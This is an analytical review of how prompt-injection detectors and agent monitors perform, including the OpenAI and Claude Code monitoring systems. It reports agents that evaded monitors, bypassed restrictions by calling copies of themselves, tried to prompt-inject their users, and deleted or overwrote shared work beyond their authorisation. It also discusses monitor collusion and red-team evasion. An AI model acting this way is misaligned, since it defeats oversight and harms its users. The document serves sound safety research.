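Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table comes from a mixture in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. A finance department whose agents regularly forward invoices and pay new suppliers may be closer to 3.9%. The model also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks. An operator would probably want those alerts, because they show that somebody is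 planting instructions, even if the agent ignored them.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the same effect for a detector of agents that fail at their tasks. Failures made up 87% of the test runs, and precision was 97% to 99%. With a recall of 63% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision would fall to 25% if one run in twenty failed, and to 6% if one in a hundred did. These two lower figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the error rates stay the same when failures are rare.

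The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per call or per session. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary calls. If the flags were independent, about 69% of sessions would contain at least one. The actual share was 59%, because flags tend to cluster in the same sessions. Estimates that assume independence therefore overstate the per-session rate somewhat. Still, a system that halted the agent at the first flag would have halted most sessions, while an analyst who reviewed only the flagged calls would have had a far lighter load.

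### Unfamiliar tools

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the training data. It is probably high in most published tests, but real agents keep getting new tools, as the long list of MCP servers in use at Elastic suggests.

To lower coverage without changing anything else, Abbasi and colleagues hid a random share of the 103 tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions.

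| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The best detector became the worst as the share of known tools fell. The ranking changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the more elaborate models would already have lost their advantage on an agent with about half its tools new. With no known tools and a 2% attack rate, fewer than 3% of the sequence model's alerts would be real attacks, even if it caught every attack.

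The sequence model represents each tool name by a list of 32 numbers that it learns during training, and all unknown tools share one list. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned useful values for that list. When hidden names filled the test sessions with unknown tools, the model's output was close to arbitrary, and in practice it shifted harmless sessions towards being classified as attacks. The combined model has a milder version of the same problem. A session with no known tools has a count of zero for every tool, a pattern that hardly occurs in training and happens to raise the score.

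Dropout on the tool inputs fixed most of this. The researchers replaced each tool name with the "unknown" marker 20% of the time while training the sequence model, so it learned to work without names. Its AUROC was 0.943 with all tools known, no worse than before, and 0.794 with none known. The false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. The behavior model still ranked sessions better when every tool was new, with an AUROC of 0.830.

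Tasks that were new to the detectors did much less harm, and no AUROC changed by more than chance would explain. In Zavrak's experiment, by contrast, a metadata detector lost most of its skill on new tasks. All the tasks in one AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so coverage stayed complete. New tools may therefore have caused part of the drop in Zavrak's experiment.

Abbasi and colleagues also trained the models on all domains but one, then tested them on the one left out. This removed all of that domain's tools from training, and the sequence model's AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. The step model, which treats a new tool name as ordinary text, stayed above 0.90 in every domain, but its threshold no longer fitted. In banking its recall was 35%, compared with 80% on the standard test, and in web browsing its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. A detector can rank sessions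 well in a new setting but raise far too many or too few alerts, so an operator has to check the threshold on local sessions.

Setting a new threshold without labelled attacks is hard. The researchers tried using 200 unlabelled sessions to choose a threshold at which the detector would raise alerts at its usual rate. This lowered the combined model's false positive rate to between 22% and 31%, but at an attack rate of 2%, it also cut the sequence model's recall to between 12% and 27%.

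AlignmentCheck also depends on tool names, because the judge uses names like `transfer_money` to identify what a call does. Hiding every name lowered the open model's AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765.

The change in ranking may not hold more generally. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When the researchers left out one group of tasks at a time on AgentDojo, the combined model did not consistently perform worse than the behavior model.

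### New data

The hardest test was to train the detectors on AgentDrift and run them on AgentDojo. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
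| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The control in the right-hand column shows that the sequence, step and word models can learn to detect AgentDojo's attacks, so they didn't fail because the attacks are impossible to detect with these features. The evidence is weaker for the behavior model, whose features work fairly poorly on AgentDojo in either case.

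They had probably learned, in large part, how each dataset was made. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones, for reasons unrelated to the attacks. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases used by the attackers appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no harmless session, so a search for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had already warned of such shortcuts in their data, after finding that 29% of the planted instructions name an address at the same invented domain. Different batches of sessions also used different invented people, so a program that only looked up who was in a session could tell attacked sessions from others with 86% accuracy. Removing the names barely changed the word model's AUROC, so the clues must be spread over many words.

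*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports the strongest published result on AgentDrift, with an F1 score of 0.983 on tasks that were new to the detector and no alerts on 218 failed attacks. Its code has not been released, so the step model is a reconstruction from the published description. The step model reached an F1 of 0.973 on the same tasks, but an AUROC of only 0.481 on AgentDojo. The original might transfer better, but there is no published evidence that it does.

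The two datasets differ in their tools, their attacks, the models that produced the sessions and what counts as a successful attack, so the experiment can't show which difference lowered the detectors' performance. King and colleagues ran a narrower test. They trained detectors on their sessions with a Claude agent, then tested them on 592 sessions in which a Mistral model ran in different software and faced the same families of attack. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.842 and a trained Llama 3.1 8B had 0.849. A third detector, TabPFN, had only 0.662, which the researchers traced to a single feature, the number of files in the temporary folder. The Claude software always wrote some there, while the other agent wrote none in 57% of its sessions. A change of agent alone therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a detector, but it can if the detector relies on a pattern specific to the old software. These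 results are quite uncertain, with standard errors of around 0.1 for XGBoost and Llama and 0.17 for TabPFN.

AlignmentCheck, which had trained on neither dataset, did far better on AgentDojo. Its AUROC was 0.930 with the open model and 0.934 with the commercial one. Abbasi and colleagues had registered their predictions before running it, which makes this part of the study more trustworthy than the parts they planned after seeing some results. But its alerts would still mostly be false:

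| AlignmentCheck's judge | Dataset | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Open model | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Commercial model | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Commercial model | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

The judge's precision of 0.320 on AgentDojo might be workable for a small security team, but it rests on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless sessions, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.59. With the same instructions, the judge's precision was only 0.054 on AgentDrift, where it flagged nearly a third of the harmless sessions. An operator who had tested it only on AgentDojo would have expected far fewer false alarms.

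AlignmentCheck may have transferred because it checks whether each action serves the user's request. It never reads the tools' results, so it can't pick up the fixed phrases that gave the word model its high score. The study can't prove this explanation, but a separate experiment supports it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared two monitors that were given the same record of each session. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, while the one that judged only the agent's current action had 0.985. The harmless sessions in this test also contained planted instructions, which the agent had refused, so a monitor couldn't tell the two kinds of session apart by reacting to suspicious text.

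These tests may overstate AlignmentCheck's lead. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo and may have refined them with those sessions in mind. On AgentDrift, the open judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the sessions, which may have helped it. The trained detectors were simple or reconstructed, and a stronger one might transfer better. AgentDrift is synthetic and AgentDojo's tasks are simulated, so neither dataset shows what the error rates would be on a company's own sessions. The attackers in both datasets also didn't adapt to the detectors, and an attacker can influence some of the features that the detectors relied on. For any given error rates, precision still falls as attacks become rarer, but the exact precision figures depend on these test conditions.

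### How early a monitor raises the alarm

Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions after they had finished, when an alert can no longer prevent a leak. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores monitors by when they raise the alarm.

StepShield contains 9,429 sessions of coding agents, written by GPT-4o and Claude 3 models and based on 127 patterns of real incidents. In the harmful ones, the agent departs from its task at a marked step, for example by copying credentials to an outside server or installing a hidden way back into the machine. The monitor judges each step before it runs and can't look ahead. Its main score is the early intervention rate:

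early intervention rate = harmful sessions first flagged between step r and step r + 3 ÷ all harmful sessions flagged

where r is the step at which the agent departs from its task. If that is step 8, a first flag at steps 8 to 11 counts. A first flag at step 5 does not, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet and the monitor has presumably reacted to something harmless.

The main test used 108 harmful and 108 harmless sessions, based on incident patterns that the researchers hadn't used in development:

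| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| 23 types of behavioral rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| Text patterns, with a language model for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |

The text patterns and the language model had similar recall, but the patterns' timing was no better than flagging a random step, which would score 0.24. On average, the patterns flagged sessions five steps too early. The language model flagged about 85% of all harmful sessions in time, and the patterns flagged about 20% (timing score multiplied by recall).

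Felicia and colleagues are among the few who report precision at a lower attack rate. Harmful sessions make up 8.1% of their full test collection, and at that rate 60% of the language model's alerts would be correct. If 2% of sessions were harmful, the same error rates would make about 26% of alerts correct.

The language model did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 sessions. Its early intervention rate was 0.59, its recall 62% and its false positive rate 36.4%, which would lower precision to about 13% at an 8.1% attack rate. The researchers prefer the smaller set because the larger one shares templates with the data they used to develop the detection patterns. The shared templates explain why the text patterns looked better on the larger set, but explain less well why the language model, which nobody trained on those templates, looked so much worse. Until someone resolves this discrepancy,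 0.89 is best read as a favorable result on 108 harmful sessions.

The paper compares the language model with people using scores from different sets of sessions. Three security engineers who read, step by step, 100 harmful sessions from the larger set reached a rate of 0.92. The model scored 0.59 on that set, but the paper calls it near-human based on its 0.89 on another set.

StepShield also makes a rare direct comparison between a per-call check and a monitor that sees some history. On the larger set, the language model had a recall of 58% when it saw only the current step, 62% when it also saw the five steps before it, and 60% when it saw the whole session so far. The early intervention rates were 0.52, 0.59 and 0.55. History therefore helped a little, and five steps helped more than the whole session. Many of StepShield's harmful actions, such as starting a cryptocurrency miner, look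 wrong on their own, so history may matter more for attacks made up of ordinary-looking calls.

Researchers disagree about when a warning counts as a false alarm. *SafetyDrift* (2026) counts warnings before the violation as successes. Its monitor caught 36 of 38 sessions with a violation, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe ones. StepShield would give no credit for a flag raised before the agent's first wrong step, even if the operator found it useful. With only 34 safe sessions, it is hard to tell whether SafetyDrift's monitor predicts violations or just flags too readily.

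Pramod and colleagues give credit for a first flag at any point from the agent's first harmful step until it completes the harmful goal. For prompt injection, their action-judging monitor's first flag fell within this window in 95% of attacked sessions. For harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, the best monitor flagged 93% of the sessions, but its first flag fell within the window in only half of them. Nearly all the other first flags came too early. The researchers read 21 of these early flags and found only one with nothing harmful before it. The others often fell on preparatory steps, so an operator might well have found them useful. A clearer fault is that most of the models tested as action-judging monitors flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

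*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors intervene in time to prevent harm and whether they leave safe sessions alone. A harmful session counts as missed if the monitor has not intervened by the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Across five test sets with 4,033 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 22.2% of the harmful sessions and interrupted 11.5% of the safe ones. ShieldAgent, an open monitor, missed only 4.7% of the harmful sessions but interrupted about two-thirds of the safe ones. StepSafe's own trained monitor, with 8 billion parameters, prevented harm about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 but interrupted 25% of safe sessions. It can also pause to ask the user a question, which is less disruptive than a block when the risk is still unclear. Even for Claude Sonnet 5, which interrupted the fewest safe sessions among the stronger monitors in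 this comparison, the published rates imply that only about 12% of alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks.

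## Monitoring of coding agents in use

In March 2026, two companies that build coding agents described how they monitor them on real work. OpenAI uses a language model to read its employees' agent sessions afterwards and sends the more serious cases to people. Anthropic's auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code, decides whether a risky action may run. Both are session-level monitors that use a language model as the judge, like AlignmentCheck. They differ in which parts of the session record the judge receives and in how much an agent can do before the monitor flags or blocks it.

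### OpenAI's review of its own agents

In *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misalignment, meaning behavior that the agent's users and developers didn't intend. In March, the monitoring model was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had read and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. OpenAI graded cases by severity and sent the higher-severity ones to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

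In the wifi session with the planted line, this monitor would have the employee's request, the planted line, any reasoning the agent wrote about it, and the email that followed. A reviewer could probably work out from these why the agent sent the email, but only after it had gone. A half-hour delay would still leave time to change a leaked password, but not to get a staff directory back.

The traffic outside the monitor's coverage, less than 0.1%, came mostly from custom or local setups, which OpenAI said it was working to include. The 99.9% figure covers only coding. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports a later estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their safeguards. METR estimated that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, which is close to OpenAI's own figure. For internal agents that used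 OpenAI's stronger models through its general programming interface, the share was only about 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. METR's pilot test also found several weaknesses in the monitoring itself, according to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026).

### Behavior found and motives inferred

The monitor found agents that encoded commands to get around monitors, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and tried to prompt inject their own users. As of March, OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of the agent's own), or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

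OpenAI's explanation is that its agents can be too eager to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, especially when the request unintentionally encourages it. OpenAI saw no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. On this account, the agents pursued the user's goal by means the user hadn't approved. Such cases are hard to catch with a monitor that checks only whether an action serves the request, because the action often does.

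Monitors can easily tell from a tool call that an agent attempted an upload, but the motive behind an action is much harder to establish, even with the full record. In one session, an agent was asked "What is the time" hundreds of times, apparently by an automated loop, and eventually replied with text telling the user to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection. Some readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. Another suggestion was that it was repeating examples of attacks from its training data, and the record is consistent with all three explanations.

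OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with reports from employees. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, plus behavior that nobody had reported. This is reassuring about conspicuous misbehavior, but it is weaker evidence about subtle misbehavior, which employees are also likely to miss. When a reader raised this, an OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring replied that a model would first have to think of a way to avoid detection, and that the monitors should detect this planning in its reasoning. That argument holds only while agents write down what they are planning. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority.

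The list of things not found is also going out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two internal coding tasks that exposed ways to disrupt its monitoring, and that no safeguard automatically stopped either task.

### Can a model report on its own kind?

OpenAI's agents and its monitor come from the same family of models, and are sometimes the same model. Monitoring is needed because nobody fully trusts these models, and one reader objected that if the latest model started scheming, it might decide not to report itself.

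The OpenAI researcher agreed that such collusion is a concern and that the company needs to watch for it and measure it. The researcher still thought it best to rely mainly on the most powerful models for now, partly because the misalignment OpenAI actually sees is an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read every session.

This is a reasonable answer for the misbehavior seen so far. An agent overly focused on finishing its own task has no obvious reason to hide another agent's misbehavior, and a monitor with the same focus would presumably try to finish its review. The reply is a weaker answer to the objection itself, which concerns misalignment that OpenAI hasn't yet found and that the monitor might conceal. Older models help as monitors if their faults differ from the newest model's. But models from one company share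 much of their training, and a small model trained to imitate a larger one may learn its faults too. A monitor from a different developer would be more independent, though OpenAI would then have to show that developer its internal work.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's work began with a problem it calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August.

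A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans and 3% of single actions. That comparison is only suggestive, because people often reject a plan simply because they prefer another. The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

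### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with automated checks. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. It handles an action in this order:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The user's own rules still apply, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
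2. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools. The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version. Its first stage answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if the second stage also objects.
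4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision back to the user.

A separate screen checks tool results before the agent reads them. If a web page or file seems to contain an attempt to take over the agent, the screen adds a warning and a reminder of the user's request to the agent's context. It leaves the suspicious text in place, so a false alarm does little harm, but the agent can still follow the planted instruction.

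If Claude Code handled the wifi request with its built-in file reader, the rules would let the agent open either guest-info.txt or admin-passwords.txt without consulting the classifier. The classifier would first have to make a decision at the email step. Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by what it does rather than how it looks. If an agent writes a program to a file in one call and runs it in the next, the classifier has to examine the program from the first call, which a check of the second call alone couldn't do.

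The instructions also require that the user has permitted an action, even if it would serve the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user might have meant only the local copies and the deletion was irreversible. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have been somebody else's.

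Agents can also pass work to subagents. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent as if they came from a user, so a task that no person asked for can look authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also checks its whole list of actions, in case something the subagent read has redirected it.

### Why the classifier doesn't read everything

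The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's text because it might mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. Anthropic also leaves out tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. AlignmentCheck's released prompt omits tool results too.

Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the tool results. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent might obey. The classifier can detect that the user never asked for this, even though it can't identify where the instruction came from.

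The drawback, as with AlignmentCheck, is that the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

The classifier did worse on real cases of overreach when Anthropic also gave it the agent's text and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favorably. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic doesn't give figures for these comparisons, but they suggest that the user's request matters mainly for preventing false alarms.

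| | OpenAI's internal monitor | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| When it judges | After the agent has acted | Before each action that the rules don't already allow |
| What the judge reads | The whole conversation, with reasoning, tool calls and results | User's messages and tool calls |
| What follows an alert | Human review within 30 minutes in the more serious cases | A block, after which the agent tries another way |
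| Main cost of a false alarm | A reviewer's time | A retry by the agent |
| Main cost of speed or delay | Harm may be done before the review | The judge has to decide quickly, with no later evidence |

OpenAI's choice to include the reasoning suits a monitor that reviews sessions afterwards, because reviewers want to know why an agent acted and have time to question its explanation. Some evidence that reasoning is valuable comes from Anthropic itself. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher playing a misbehaving agent got past Anthropic's internal monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

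A company can use both after-the-fact monitoring and blocking classifiers, so that each covers some of the other's gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both among the safeguards on its staff's use of its models.

### Error rates on single actions

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, to measure false positives.
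- 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorized. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged later.
- 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
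| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of blocked calls from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also makes the classifier miss more than twice as much overreach. Anthropic accepted this because frequent blocks would make users go back to switching off all the checks.

The 17% miss rate represents nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% figure may also be too low, because Anthropic adjusted the first stage with these same cases in mind and the set can't include overreach that nobody noticed. However, the cases come from real work, unlike those used to test almost all detectors in the published research, and Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number".

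In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent chose to overwrite the project's history on the server. In others, the user had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

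The 0.4% figure may not apply to Anthropic's customers, because its employees know the tool well and may work differently. Anthropic also doesn't say how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless, or whether they include the file reads and edits that never reach the classifier. If they do, the classifier blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless calls it judges.

### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

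For the August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

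The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, which gives the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
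| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, requiring approval from both a person and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

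The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but it is less clear how well the result applies to real work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer would. They also knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the agent's work, which should help a classifier that compares commands with the user's request. The classifier's 83% recall on real overreach is probably a better guide to how it would handle subtler cases. The published comparison also includes no harmless commands, so it measures only recall, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

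Anthropic designed and paid for the study and sells the product that performed best in it, though the vendor recorded the testers' decisions. An outside researcher later reported successful attacks on auto mode.

### Tests that Anthropic commissioned

Two outside companies also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

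The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public or private. In the GitHub demonstration, that fact distinguished an ordinary pull request from a leak. The software looks it up itself, so the classifier gains evidence without reading text that an outsider might have written. This seems a sensible way to recover some of the information Anthropic lost by leaving out the tool results.

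Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode or any other safeguard. The test is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, but it provides very little evidence about auto mode, because almost no attacks succeeded without its monitor.

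The same test is more informative about Auto-review, a similar setting in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. If nothing else differed between the two settings, Auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had already released a newer version by the time Anthropic published these results.

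### Rates per action and per session

Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% can't be compared directly with the 3.8% that Abbasi and colleagues found for AlignmentCheck with a commercial model on AgentDojo, because Anthropic counted actions and Abbasi and colleagues counted sessions. If auto mode's errors were independent, a harmless session with ten judged actions would have a 3.9% chance of at least one false block, which is close to AlignmentCheck's rate. Clustered errors would lower that chance, but the 0.4% alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

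Miss rates are even harder to convert into the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action. An agent that makes three attempts and needs only one to succeed will succeed 43% of the time. If its plan needs three dangerous actions and fails when any one is blocked, it will succeed only 0.5% of the time. A monitor with the same miss rate per action can therefore be weak or very strong, depending on the attack.

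A false block in auto mode is also less serious than a false alarm about a session, because the block usually causes one retry, while the alarm may take up an hour of an analyst's time. Auto mode can therefore tolerate more false alarms. This tolerance matters because if one in a thousand of the actions it judges were dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct.

Anthropic also reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one block. It presents this as evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks. However, if a typical session had 26 judged actions, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same 10% even with no dangerous actions. Without a review of the blocks, readers can't tell from the figure how many were correct.

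A language model graded customers' sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence from real work supports the result of the study with paid testers. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different jobs. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode were no safer.

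### What developers' figures can show

Developers have access to a large number of real sessions, which outside researchers mostly lack. They can use these sessions to measure how often a monitor interrupts ordinary work and to collect misbehavior that nobody would have thought to invent, such as when OpenAI's agent tried to prompt inject its user.

Developers are poorly placed to show how many bad sessions their monitors miss. Counting the misses requires an independent way to find bad sessions, and employees' reports and old alerts find only some of them. Developers also choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't rerun the tests on private sessions.

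In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards such as monitoring.

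Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR judged the public evidence too favorable, but the reviewers had only the report and no access to the monitoring systems, so they don't say by how much. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and made no redactions. Outsiders can't examine the examples behind METR's judgment.
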